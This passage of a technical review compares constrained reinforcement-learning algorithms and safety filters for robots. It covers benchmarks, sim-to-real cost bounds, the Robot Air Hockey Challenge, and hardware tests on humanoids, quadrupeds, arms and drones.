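On an easier task, in which a one-legged hopping robot had to obey a speed limit, CPO had no cost in any recorded episode and earned a reward of 880, about as much as SB-TRPO. The task is easier because the robot can always slow down to obey the limit and doesn't have to find a way through randomly placed hazards.

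The comparison somewhat favours SB-TRPO because Wagner and colleagues tuned its main setting but ran the other algorithms with SafePO's defaults. They also gave some of the other algorithms a budget of 15 to test whether a looser target would help. On the easier tasks, these algorithms used the extra allowance and became less safe, with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, they earned somewhat more reward but again had fewer cost-free episodes.

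### From robots to production schedules

These tasks all involve simulated robots, but *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight OmniSafe algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations, blending chemicals and ordering stock. Its main results cover eight cases with a budget of 25. The average cost was within budget in only 22 of the 64 combinations of algorithm and case. TRPO with a multiplier did best, meeting the budget in five of the eight cases, followed by CPO with four.

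In three cases, no algorithm met the budget. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the problems. A small change to a production plan can start a different sequence of tasks or leave a later task without material, whereas a small change to a robot's steering usually changes its path only slightly. Constrained algorithms learn by making small changes and following the trend in cost, which is hard to do when the cost jumps abruptly.

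A budget of 25 also means something different in each problem, because the designers chose the penalty for each kind of violation. In a maintenance problem, for example, the cost of interrupting a repair grows exponentially with the number of days left. The simulator records this cost, then corrects the action so that the repair continues. The logged cost therefore measures what the policy requested, just as a count of a safety filter's interventions would.

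Ramanujam and colleagues also recorded violations of each constraint separately during training, which shows trade-offs that a single total would not. In the blending problem, material may not flow into and out of a blender at the same time, and the tanks have limits. CPO, CRPO and TRPO with a multiplier quickly stopped breaking the tank limits, but over the same period they broke the flow rule more and more often. At a plant that separates air into liquid gases, the same three algorithms first produced too much and overfilled the tanks. Once they had largely learned to avoid this, they began to miss some deliveries. Some other algorithms rarely missed a delivery, but only because they were still overfilling the tanks.

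In the stock-ordering problem, all eight algorithms finished with zero constraint cost, but their rewards ranged from −14,387 to 7,599. A simple rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls below a threshold earned 10,949, within 3% of the best possible reward. Ramanujam and colleagues don't report the rule's constraint cost, so it is unclear whether it respected every limit. Even so, a rule like this is worth trying before training a policy.

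Training costs did not always predict evaluation costs. For P3O, the two differed by more than 100 units and more than 30% in four of the eight cases, so an engineer who read only the training log would have misjudged those policies' evaluation costs.

### Keeping a budget without practice

An agent that learns from recordings has to meet its budget without having tried any actions itself. Brahmanage and Kumar compared their budget-updating method, BCRL, with four others on the 38 tasks in the DSRL collection. They trained each method with three seeds, then tested it in simulation with three budgets and 20 episodes. The table gives average cost as a multiple of the budget, with normalised reward in brackets. Costs above 1 are over budget.

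| Method | Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks | Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | Driving, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 0.57 (0.38) | 0.67 (0.58) | 0.81 (0.69) |
| Constraint-adaptive policy switching | 0.76 (0.36) | 0.86 (0.57) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Constrained decision transformer | 1.06 (0.54) | 1.04 (0.68) | 0.80 (0.42) |
| Latent safety-constrained policy | 1.10 (0.34) | 1.01 (0.60) | 1.24 (0.74) |
| Constraint-conditioned actor-critic | 3.18 (0.41) | 1.07 (0.54) | 0.07 (−0.06) |

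BCRL was the only method with an average cost within budget on all 38 tasks. On 16 of them, it earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within budget, although methods that went over budget often earned more. The method's own developers reported these results, which vary widely around the averages. On one button-pressing task, BCRL's average cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs are never negative, at least one result in that average must have been more than five times the budget.

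Brahmanage and Kumar also trained the methods on about two years of recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. In the test, one simulated ship followed the learned policy while the others repeated their recorded routes. The policy incurred a cost when its ship came within 555 metres of another. BCRL's ship came that close in 26% of trials, compared with 30% for the human captains, and reached its destination in 88%. The constraint-conditioned actor-critic had the lowest rate of close encounters, 11%, but never reached its destination. The test is somewhat artificial because the other ships could not react, as real crews would.

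### Why the same algorithm scores so differently

| Algorithm | CRAX: cases with average cost below 25 | Point robot, zero budget: episodes with no cost | SafeOR-Gym: cases within a budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | 96% with PPO | 47% with PPO, 79% with TRPO | 5 of 8 with TRPO, 2 of 8 with SAC |
| PID multiplier | 79% with PPO | 81% with PPO | 1 of 8 with SAC |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 34% | 3 of 8 |
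| P3O | 71% | 64% | 3 of 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | Not tested | 3 of 8 |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "safe". The middle column counts single episodes, while the other two count cases in which an average was low enough. FOCOPS can therefore score 83% in one column and 34% in another, and both results can be correct.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained for 25 times as many steps as Wagner and colleagues, and let the penalty weight in FOCOPS rise as high as 100. Wagner and colleagues list a value of 2 for this weight. If that was an upper limit, the penalty may have been too weak to enforce a zero budget.

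Algorithms with the same name can also work differently. The original P3O uses a fixed penalty weight. In CRAX, the weight starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% at a time while the policy is over budget, up to a maximum of 50. Wagner and colleagues describe a version whose weight rises steadily to a fixed limit. These differences may help explain why P3O won more cases than any other algorithm in CRAX but earned almost no reward in OmniSafe's own benchmark.

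Whether a policy keeps its budget also depends on the task. SAC, a learning algorithm that reuses old data, met the budget with a multiplier on all four CRAX tasks Tomilin and colleagues tested it on, but in only two of the eight planning cases.

Results agree much better when the set-ups are similar. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot under the same speed limit in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, using separate implementations of PPO with a multiplier. Both agents reached a reward of about 3,000, with costs that oscillated around 25. This suggests that differences in tasks and settings explain more of the disagreement than programming errors do.

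### How strict a budget can training meet?

There is fairly good evidence that trained policies keep an expected budget on simulated robots. With long training and exact measurements, a multiplier usually brings the average cost to within one or two units of the target, so an engineer who needs the true average to be below 25 should train with a lower budget. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO with a multiplier, the policies adapted to budgets of 15 and 35 on every task. Lowering the budget to 15 reduced the reward by much more than raising it to 35 increased it, so the extra margin can sacrifice a lot of reward. For planning problems with abrupt constraints, the evidence does not show that policies keep even the expected budget.

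There is little evidence that trained policies stay within a budget of 25 in every episode, because none of these four comparisons ranks algorithms by how many episodes exceed it. Wagner and colleagues come closest by counting the episodes without cost. On the Point robot's task, the best algorithm completed 88% of episodes without cost, so its chance of completing ten in a row is only about 28%. CPO's perfect record with the hopping robot covers 250 episodes. Even if these were independent, up to about 1% of future episodes could still break the speed limit. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their algorithm with safeguards that remain active after training.

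## Does a budget met in simulation hold on a real robot?

Researchers usually test a policy in the same simulator they used to train it. A physical robot may be slightly heavier, have less grip or respond to commands later than the simulated one, and engineers call the resulting difference in behaviour the sim-to-real gap. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the policy across many copies of the simulator with different masses, friction levels and motor strengths.

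When the task has a budget, domain randomisation normally limits the cost averaged over all these copies. Suppose half the copies have a grippy floor and half have a slippery one, and a policy's average cost is 10 on the grippy floors and 40 on the slippery ones. The overall average is 25, which meets a budget of 25. If the real floor is slippery, the robot's average cost will be about 40.

### How much higher can the real cost be?

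As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove an upper limit on the real cost of a policy π:

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + γ·L·D/(1 − γ)

C_sim is the discounted cost averaged over the simulators. D, the mismatch, is the average distance between the next state in a simulator and the next state on the real machine, over the situations the policy visits in simulation. When outcomes are random, this distance is the L1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would make the simulated outcomes match the real ones. L is the most that the expected future cost on the real machine can change per unit of distance. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, and it appears because an error can do harm at each step.

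Suppose a policy has a simulated cost of 24 against a budget of 25, and L is 20 units of cost per metre:

| Mismatch per step | γ | Added term | Highest possible real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.99 | 2.0 | 26 |
| 5 mm | 0.99 | 9.9 | 34 |
| 1 mm | 0.999 | 20.0 | 44 |

The last row keeps L at 20, although a longer horizon would usually raise L too. The real cost can be much lower than the limit, because some errors don't affect safety and others make the robot safer.

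As and colleagues also construct a case in which an arbitrarily small mismatch makes a policy exceed its budget. The robot chooses once, at the start, between two actions. In the simulators, action A has a 60% chance of leading to a state that gives both reward and cost at every later step, and otherwise leads to a state with neither. Action B has a 50% chance of leading to the first state. The budget allows 60%, so training picks A, which earns more reward and exactly meets the budget. On the real robot both probabilities are 10 points higher, so A exceeds the budget and B would have met it. The same happens with a gap of 1 point or 0.1, because a policy trained to the limit has no margin. Lagrange multipliers tend to produce such policies.

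### Adding uncertainty to the cost

SPiDR, which Wendl and colleagues used to train SOOPER's backup policies, creates a margin by raising the cost wherever the simulators disagree. At each training step, the program copies the robot's current state and action into several further simulators with different random parameters. It then trains on

cost + λ·v

where v is the variance of the predicted next states, added up over all the quantities that describe the state. The budget stays the same, and the robot continues in its original simulator.

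Suppose four simulators predict a car's speed after the next step. On a straight they predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 m/s, a variance of 0.005. In a sharp turn they predict 1.5, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.5 m/s, a variance of 0.125. Multiplying the variance by a λ of 45 adds about 0.2 to the total counted against the budget for the step on the straight, and about 5.6 for the step in the turn. A budget of 25 therefore allows only four such steps in turns, even if the car never hits anything.

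In one recorded run of a four-legged robot, the disagreement stayed at or below 0.2 for most of the run but jumped to 0.66 and 0.86 at two moments when the robot was unstable. The method needs little extra computing. On three simulated tasks, eight additional simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using 32 lengthened training only slightly.

### What the proof needs and the code cannot measure

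As and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way meets the budget on the real machine if the added cost is at least as large as the true effect of the mismatch. Calculating that effect requires L and D, which both depend on how the real machine behaves. The code therefore uses the disagreement v in place of D, and a constant λ that the engineer tunes to cover everything else.

A second theorem shows that, with high probability, the true mismatch D is at most the sum of three terms: a constant times v, an error from using a limited number of simulators, and a term for how far the real machine lies from the simulators as a group. Adding simulators reduces the second term but not the third. If every simulator leaves out motor delay, for example, their predictions may match closely and all be wrong. The guarantee therefore requires simulators that are close to the real machine, which only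 data from that machine can confirm.

The proof also assumes that expected future cost changes smoothly with the robot's state. In both hardware tests, as in SOOPER's, the cost jumps when the robot crosses a limit, so this assumption is doubtful. However, random disturbances can smooth out these jumps in the expected cost.

As and colleagues recommend choosing λ on the real machine, starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment can be safe without any real data, but only if the initial λ is large enough. The best values therefore come partly from hardware trials. On the race car, they tested values from 45 to 65, and 45 met the budget while still letting the car reach its goal.

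### A race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them without a safety filter on a remote-controlled race car like the one in the SOOPER tests and on a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal behind three obstacles | Follow commands to walk and turn |
| Cost per step | Kinetic energy while touching an obstacle, plus 1 outside the arena | 1 if any joint is beyond 75% of its limit |
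| Real trials | 5 | 10 |
| Domain randomisation | Within budget in simulation, over it on the car | Within budget in simulation, over it on the robot |
| SPiDR | Within budget in both | Within budget in both |

A chart by As and colleagues shows that policies trained with plain domain randomisation had a real-world constraint cost 6.2 times SPiDR's on one robot and 26.1 times on the other. These ratios overstate how far the policies exceeded the budget, because SPiDR's cost was below it. Even so, both policies looked acceptable in the simulation log and failed on the real robots.

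The joint constraint guards against collisions between the robot's legs, which can happen before any joint reaches its mechanical limit. Its cost is easy to measure accurately because sensors in the joints measure every angle directly. On the car, a motion-capture system records the position, but software estimates the speed, so the kinetic energy in the logged cost is less certain.

As and colleagues report the average cost across five training runs with several trajectories each. These averages are good evidence that the constraint on expected cost held on these two machines, but they do not show how often a single drive exceeded the budget. Even ten trials without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of 26%.

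The Go1 result also held with a second learning algorithm. When As and colleagues replaced SAC with PPO, SPiDR again met the budget on the robot, while domain randomisation met it only in simulation. They also tried RAMU, an earlier robust method, which followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial. RAMU was at a disadvantage because it trained in a single simulator without randomisation, and As and colleagues suggest that combining RAMU with randomisation might have worked better.

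### Lower budgets and wider ranges

Training with a stricter budget was not enough to close the gap on the race car, though it is good advice when the only problem is noise in the average. When As and colleagues cut the simulated budget to 7.5 and then to 0, the real cost fell but stayed over the original budget. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A lower budget also adds the same margin everywhere, so it makes the car more cautious on an easy straight as well as in a turn that the simulator predicts badly.

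Wider randomisation did not solve the problem either, at least in simulation. As and colleagues varied a throttle parameter that affects the car's speed, widening its range in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policy went over budget in the test simulator at every step. The test simulator included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour that the training simulator left out, and no throttle setting could reproduce them. SPiDR met the budget in this test even though its simulators all lacked tyre forces too, because the disagreement between them was, in this case, a good enough guide to where they were wrong.

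The race car was one of six simulated tasks with a deliberate mismatch. SPiDR's policies met the budget on all six, while those trained in a single simulator and those trained with domain randomisation exceeded it on every task. But on a humanoid walking task, the extra cost was barely larger than the difference it had to cover, so a slightly greater mismatch could have caused SPiDR's policy to exceed the budget.

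A stricter kind of constraint does not by itself ensure that a policy stays within budget when the physics changes. As and colleagues trained PPO on a pole-balancing task with Sauté, which aims to keep every episode within budget. With λ at zero, the policy still broke the constraint under new physics. Sauté's penalty had fitted the policy to the costs of actions in the training simulators, and those costs did not match the ones in the new simulator.

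### Limits on legged robots

Several groups have used constraints to train walking robots. *Not Only Rewards but Also Constraints* (Yunho Kim and colleagues, 2024) and a 2023 evaluation of constrained algorithms for legged locomotion by Joonho Lee and colleagues both combine a CMDP with domain randomisation. According to As and colleagues, who propose a competing method, these groups use constraints mainly to shape gait style, judge real behaviour largely by eye and check the limits in simulation.

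If that description is right, these studies show that the gaits transferred to real robots, but unlike the Go1 test, they don't show whether the robots stayed within their limits. A robot that walks well outdoors after constrained training could still exceed a joint limit several times a minute without anyone noticing, particularly if the limit has a margin built in, as the Go1's does. Joint angles would usually be easy to check, since the robot already measures them to control its legs. Contact forces and foot clearance are harder to check because many robots have no sensor that measures them directly.

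### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge

A 2023 competition, described in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024), tested whether learned controllers could respect hard limits in a fast game. A seven-jointed industrial arm holds a mallet and plays on a full-sized table, receiving a command every 20 milliseconds. Entrants could train in an ideal simulator, but the organisers scored them in a modified one with a different arm model, noisy measurements, disturbances to the puck and temporary losses of puck tracking. Entrants could run one evaluation a day in the modified simulator and download the data.

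Each controller played 1,000 ten-second episodes of each of three skills: hitting, defending and moving the puck into position. In every episode, it received penalty points for each type of limit it broke:

| Limit | Points per episode |
|---|---|
| The mallet stays inside the table's edges and within 2 cm of the correct height | 3 |
| Joint positions stay within range | 2 |
| Joint speeds stay within range | 1 |
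| Each decision takes less than 20 ms | 0.5 to 2 |

The organisers called a controller "deployable" if it had no more than 500 points. This threshold is generous because a controller could exceed a joint speed limit in half of its episodes and still qualify. The points also don't reflect how often a limit was broken within an episode or by how much.

The results for five controllers show how differently safety and skill can rank them. The penalty column gives each controller's worst skill.

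| Controller | Main approach | Overall score | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Planning with a model, plus learned predictions | 73.8 | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | Skills learned with PPO, chosen by fixed rules | 66.2 | 341 |
| RL3_polimi | Learned rules and reinforcement learning | 41.0 | 920 |
| SpaceR | One policy trained with a learned model | 34.4 | 221 |
| ATACOM, the organisers' safe learning baseline | Learning restricted to permitted movements | 27.8 | 33 |

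Another entrant had no penalty points but never scored a goal in the hitting task. RL3_polimi had only 1.5 penalty points when defending but 920 when hitting, so few penalties on one task did not predict few on the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that controllers trained with penalties can obey the limits in familiar situations but fail badly in unfamiliar ones. Controllers with more engineered parts, such as a calculation that converts a desired mallet position into joint angles, complied better.

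In the tournament that followed, a 15-minute game counted as 90 episodes, and the threshold for "deployable" was 45 penalty points. The winner, AiRLIHockey, had between 54 and 78 penalty points in each of its 11 games. Air-HocKIT lost several early matches because of a fault in its code, including one in which it led 57–2 but had 238.5 penalty points. After the team fixed the fault, it had no more than 17 in any game, a larger change than most of the differences between learning methods.

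The organisers then put the top three controllers on real arms, where all three performed considerably worse than in simulation. Gathering measurements, computing an action and carrying it out took about 40 milliseconds, or two control steps. The controllers had not trained with this delay, so movements that were reasonable in simulation could become unsafe. The team tuned the controllers by hand and put a safety layer between them and the motors. The layer checked each command for collisions with the table and for speeds the arm could not reach, and it corrected the mallet's height. Liu and colleagues call this layer fundamental to avoiding damage.

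With these changes, the arms played complete games with only minor problems, such as a mallet flipping over. The games did not count towards the result, and they tested the controllers and the safety layer together. Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that their modified simulator closely predicts what to expect on the real arms. That seems fair for the ranking, since the planning-based controller also played best on the real table. It seems less fair for safety, because the controllers were scored in simulation without the safety layer.

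Liu and colleagues planned to score the real-robot stage in later editions and were considering providing real data too. In 2024, Chuck and colleagues published another air hockey benchmark that focuses more on perception and uses a smaller table with slower movements.

### Does robustness cost performance?

A common objection to robust training is that a policy prepared for every plausible machine will perform worse on the actual one. The argument is that any extra cost rules out some policies. As and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. In their pole-balancing task, only one value of λ met the budget at every level of mismatch, and it also reduced the reward somewhat.

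On the real machines, the loss of reward was small or absent. The race car earned more reward with SPiDR than with plain domain randomisation, because the less cautious policy drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to the robot. A cautious policy can be better at its task when poor control causes both the cost and the lost reward.

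In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) present a method that limits the highest cost at any step. It prepares for the worst case by adding a margin to its predictions and varying gravity during training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a limit on motor effort, the method earned less reward in training than two methods that trained with normal gravity. When all the policies ran under varied gravity, it earned the most reward and stayed under the limit. This test somewhat favoured the method because gravity varied slightly less than it had in training. They did not test it on hardware.

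In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) used a simpler method, adding random noise to the actions of Safety-Gymnasium's Point robot during training. The theory was that a robot able to cope with disturbed commands would also cope with changed physics. Most of the policies were safe in the simulator used for training and earned about the same reward with noise as without it. Zubia and colleagues then tested each policy with 64 combinations of mass and friction, between half and one and a half times the original values. The table gives the average cost under the worst combination.

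| Task | Budget | No noise | Noise level 0.29 | Best of all noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 5 | 805 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Five hazards in changing places | 8 | 863 | 96 | 91 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases in changing places | 25 | 537 | 859 | 90 |

Noise made the policy robust in the easiest task with almost no loss of reward, but no noise level met the budget in the two harder tasks. Even in the easiest task, the effect was erratic, with a worst cost of 874 at a noise level of 0.12 and 135 at 0.35. Zubia and colleagues warn that their results can't show which level is best, so the drop from 805 to 3.2 may partly reflect a lucky training run. An engineer using this method would have to test each finished policy under changed physics instead of relying on the noise setting.

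Robust policies also helped train new agents, though not always. Zubia and colleagues used them as guides that take over from a new agent, the student, once it incurs a cost. On a robot with 50% more mass and half the friction, a student with a robust guide had almost no excess cost from the start and earned more reward early on than one with an ordinary guide. Another guide was safe on its own under nearly all conditions, but its student learned poorly in the worst ones.

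The training algorithm may cause some of the loss in reward that robust methods appear to suffer. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that when the constraint has to hold for the worst plausible machine, a Lagrange multiplier may fail to find the best policy that satisfies it. The two orders of optimisation described earlier reach the same value in ordinary constrained problems under certain assumptions, but they generally don't in robust problems.

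Mukhopadhyay and colleagues show that a limit on peak cost can cause the same difficulty even without uncertainty about the machine. In their example, an agent can leave, which earns 4 and ends the episode, or stay, which earns 8, has a cost of 0.5 and returns it to the same choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, always staying earns 80 and always leaving earns 4. The average peak cost may not exceed 0.4, so an agent that makes a fresh decision at each step must leave with a probability of at least 20%, and it earns at most 25.7. No penalty weight leads to this policy, because always staying is best below a weight of 152 and always leaving is best above it.

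The agent could do better by deciding once, at the start of each episode, whether to stay. If it stays throughout 80% of episodes and leaves immediately in the others, its average peak is still 0.4 and it earns 64.8. In both cases, 80% of episodes reach a peak of 0.5 because the 0.4 limit applies only to the average.

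## Do safety filters prevent violations on real robots?

Few hardware studies compare a robot with and without its filter, and the air hockey games did not include this comparison either. *FAITH* (2026), for example, demonstrates a learned filter on a humanoid that recovers from a push while avoiding boxes, but states that its hardware tests provide no safety statistics. In the clearest comparison, a filter prevented most violations on a walking humanoid and all of them in simulation.

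### A humanoid with and without its filter

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put a barrier-function filter around a walking policy on a Unitree H1 humanoid. The filter runs 400 times a second, computing joint accelerations that stay close to the policy's commands and respect limits on motor torque, joint position, joint speed and the distance between body parts. The policy had been trained with constraints on some of these quantities, but not on joint speed.

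| Violations per second | Real robot, policy alone | Real robot, with filter | Simulation, policy alone | Simulation, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 3.14 | 0 |

Total violations fell by 92%, almost entirely because the filter eliminated torque violations. Torque is the easiest of these limits to enforce, since a program can cap the command. The filter made little difference to joint speed, which also depends on what happens when a foot hits the ground. Each run lasted about a minute, so the rates correspond to roughly 63 and 48 speed violations, a difference that could be due to chance. A second version of the filter, which was designed to preserve the policy's accelerations instead of its torques, had 1.32 speed violations per second, more than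 the policy alone.

Muraccioli and colleagues link the remaining violations to errors in the filter's model. The mass in the manufacturer's model file differed from the real robot's by more than 8 kg, over 10% of its weight, and they could correct this only approximately. The filter also estimates outside forces from the robot's motion and smooths the estimate, so the estimate lags when a foot strikes the floor. With such errors, their analysis guarantees only that joint speeds exceed the limit by no more than an amount that grows with the error.

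The filter did better on a Kinova arm, which is bolted down and accepts torque commands directly. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the policy alone exceeded a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits.

In a simulated test at high walking speed, the humanoid's policy alone lasted a median of 2.6 seconds before a trial ended, usually because the robot broke a joint limit. With the filter, which had no constraint on balance, the robot broke no limits and lasted about 3 seconds, but every trial ended in a fall.

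### Footstep plans that arrive too late

The H1's filter needs about 0.35 milliseconds per decision. A filter that simulates the whole robot several steps ahead needs hundreds. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, built one for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Its walking policy receives the places where the feet should land and computes joint movements 50 times a second. The filter changes only those landing places:

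1. It simulates the next five planned footsteps with full physics.
2. If the simulated robot touches an obstacle, it generates hundreds of altered plans and moves any foothold that is too close to an obstacle.
3. It simulates these plans, combines the best into a new plan and repeats the search for a set number of iterations.

The robot keeps walking according to the old plan while the search runs. The table shows simulation results using "replica exchange", which runs 20 searches in parallel, some exploring more widely than others, and lets them swap plans.

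| Iterations | Computing time | Planning steps with a predicted violation | Time steps with actual contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

The last two columns use different units, so their trends can be compared directly but 6.5 and 45.8 cannot. Going from three to six iterations improved the plans, but the robot hit obstacles more often. The rise in contacts is about six times its standard error over the ten runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. During a 639-millisecond search, the policy issues about 32 more commands, compared with 13 in 259 milliseconds, and the robot is no longer where the plan assumed when the search finishes.

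Contacts rose in the same way with two other search methods. They also rose with a lookahead of eight footsteps, which took 797 milliseconds and led to 40.2 contact steps. Shirwatkar and colleagues believe this trade-off is fundamental to filters that plan while the robot moves.

Even with the faster settings, contact occurred in about 30 time steps. Most of these contacts happened when a leg hit an obstacle while moving between two safe footholds, or when the policy added an intermediate step. The filter can move a foothold, but it cannot control the leg's path or make the policy hit its target accurately.

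These results also depend on exact knowledge of the surroundings. The filter receives the shape and position of every obstacle in advance, and in the simulations this information was perfect. The search penalizes collisions heavily but does not rule them out, and Shirwatkar and colleagues state that the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety.

On the real Go2, an external computer ran the search and sent footholds to the robot through a cable. The robot walked through clutter and around a box and some poles, and every run succeeded. The measurements cover how far the filter changed the plan, the plan's cost in the search and the computing time, which was about 200 milliseconds for six footsteps and 400 for eight, but not contacts with obstacles. Shirwatkar and colleagues conclude that slow planning does not endanger stability, because the policy keeps the robot walking. That seems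 right, but a stable robot can still step on obstacles, and the hardware runs do not show whether longer planning made this more common.

### Delay and sensing error

A robot can also break a limit even when the filter is fast enough, because its body lags behind its commands. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an operator with a virtual-reality headset guide the arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid to one of two wall switches. A filter was meant to keep the tool at least 50 mm from the other switch. The commands respected this limit exactly, but the arm's measured distance fell to 49.04 mm, probably because of the lag. An error of about 1 mm is harmless with a 50 mm margin but would nearly have caused contact with a 1 mm margin.

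Delay matters more when a robot moves quickly. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a filter that was just cautious enough to prevent violations in simulation allowed small ones on a real G1 humanoid, particularly during fast movements. According to the paper, the main differences from simulation were delay, sensor noise and model error.

A margin can absorb small errors. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a drone whose filter merges many obstacle constraints into one safety value. During a flight along a cluttered hallway, this value dipped slightly below its limit of zero several times, but the drone still satisfied every original constraint.

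Hardware tests rarely separate sensing error from other differences from simulation. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, isolated sensing error in a simulator by corrupting only the distances that the filter receives and leaving the physics unchanged. Random errors sharply increased collisions under a filter that pushes the robot away from obstacles, while collisions under a barrier-function filter stayed fairly stable. But when the distances were delayed, the pushing filter had the fewest collisions. A filter that works well with noisy distances may therefore work poorly with delayed ones. The experiments used one task and few runs, so the finding that the ranking depends on the type of error is more reliable than the rankings themselves.

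Random noise does not represent every way cameras can fail. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter that judges a robot arm's safety from images without depth. When the arm and an obstacle overlapped in the image, the filter struggled to tell whether they were touching or one was behind the other. This was the main cause of failure in tasks where the filter performed poorly.

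### When the solver finds no answer

When a filter's optimisation problem has no solution, or the solver runs out of time, the robot still needs a command. The filters in these studies supply it in different ways:

- Liu and colleagues hold the arm at its last commanded position. This is sensible for a slow arm near a fixed switch, but it would not help a robot in mid-stride.
- *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) repeats the last command. Its solver missed the 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes of operation.
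- The simplest filter in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) passes on the unfiltered command. Since more obstacles make the problem unsolvable more often, this filter tends to stop working where the robot needs it most.
- Muraccioli and colleagues either damp the joints or return control to the policy with capped torque.

On simulated uneven ground, the two versions of the H1 filter had no solution about 5% and 11% of the time. Neither fallback restores the guarantee, and which one was used did not significantly affect how long the robot stayed up.

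Ghosh and colleagues also saw repeated "No Solution" messages from the solver but did not count them. Their barrier-function filter had no collision steps with five obstacles, 35 with fifteen and 106 with thirty. Without a record of when the solver failed, readers cannot tell how many of these collision steps happened during those failures.

### Predicting the harm itself

Most filters enforce a stand-in for harm, such as a minimum distance, which can forbid useful contact. *Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a physics simulator to predict the harm directly. In its main example, a robot arm may push a cereal box but not topple it.

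For each decision on the real arm, the filter considers nine possible commands and runs 500 short simulations. In each simulation, a backup policy pulls the arm back, and the simulator checks whether the box still falls over. The filter then computes a command close to the operator's and blends in more of the backup as the danger grows, until only the backup acts at the edge of the safe region.

The guarantee is only that, without disturbances, the simulated backup avoids failure at each checked instant up to the end of the simulation. It does not cover the time between checks, and any error in the simulator weakens it.

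In simulation, the filter kept a box of uncertain mass from toppling in 46 of 50 trials (92%). The four failures are compatible with a true failure rate from 2% to 19%. Knoedler and colleagues do not explain why those trials failed.

The hardware test used an xArm 7 and a box whose size and weight the filter knew. Decisions took 45 milliseconds on average and 66 at most. The camera's estimates of the box's position contained errors. Knoedler and colleagues allowed for these errors in the simulations, so the filter intervened earlier than necessary, which reduced performance but not safety. They present two representative trials, which show that the method can run on a real arm but cannot establish how often it fails.

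The simulator makes the filter easy to adapt. In a simulated driving task, removing one of two obstacles and retraining the prediction model left the filter's success rate almost unchanged at 94%. The success rate of a filter that stored its safety judgements in a neural network fell from 100% to 11% because the network still reflected the old layout.

### Does training with the filter help?

A policy trained without a safety filter may keep choosing actions that the filter has to correct, which makes the robot's motion jerky. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied this problem on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, flying a figure of eight. They made three changes to training: a predictive filter corrected the policy's actions, the reward penalized each correction, and episodes started only from states in which the filter could find a safe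 plan.

Each policy was trained in simulation, then flown five times on the real drone with the filter on. The maximum reward was 375.

| Training | Reward on the real drone | Abruptness of the commands |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 264 | 237 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 312 | 144 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 0.1 | 314 | 235 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 316 | 200 |
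| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 306 | 154 |

Training with the filter raised the reward by up to 20% over the plain policy, but by less than 2% over a policy trained only with a penalty for violations. The penalty-trained policy also flew more smoothly. Markgraf and colleagues cite this work as hardware confirmation that penalising corrections helps. The flights support this for smoothness, since a heavier penalty made the commands less abrupt, but it hardly changed the reward.

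The study's tables do not include intervention counts, so abruptness is the nearest measure of how much the policy and the filter conflicted. The hardware results also include violations only from training in the simulator, not from the flights.

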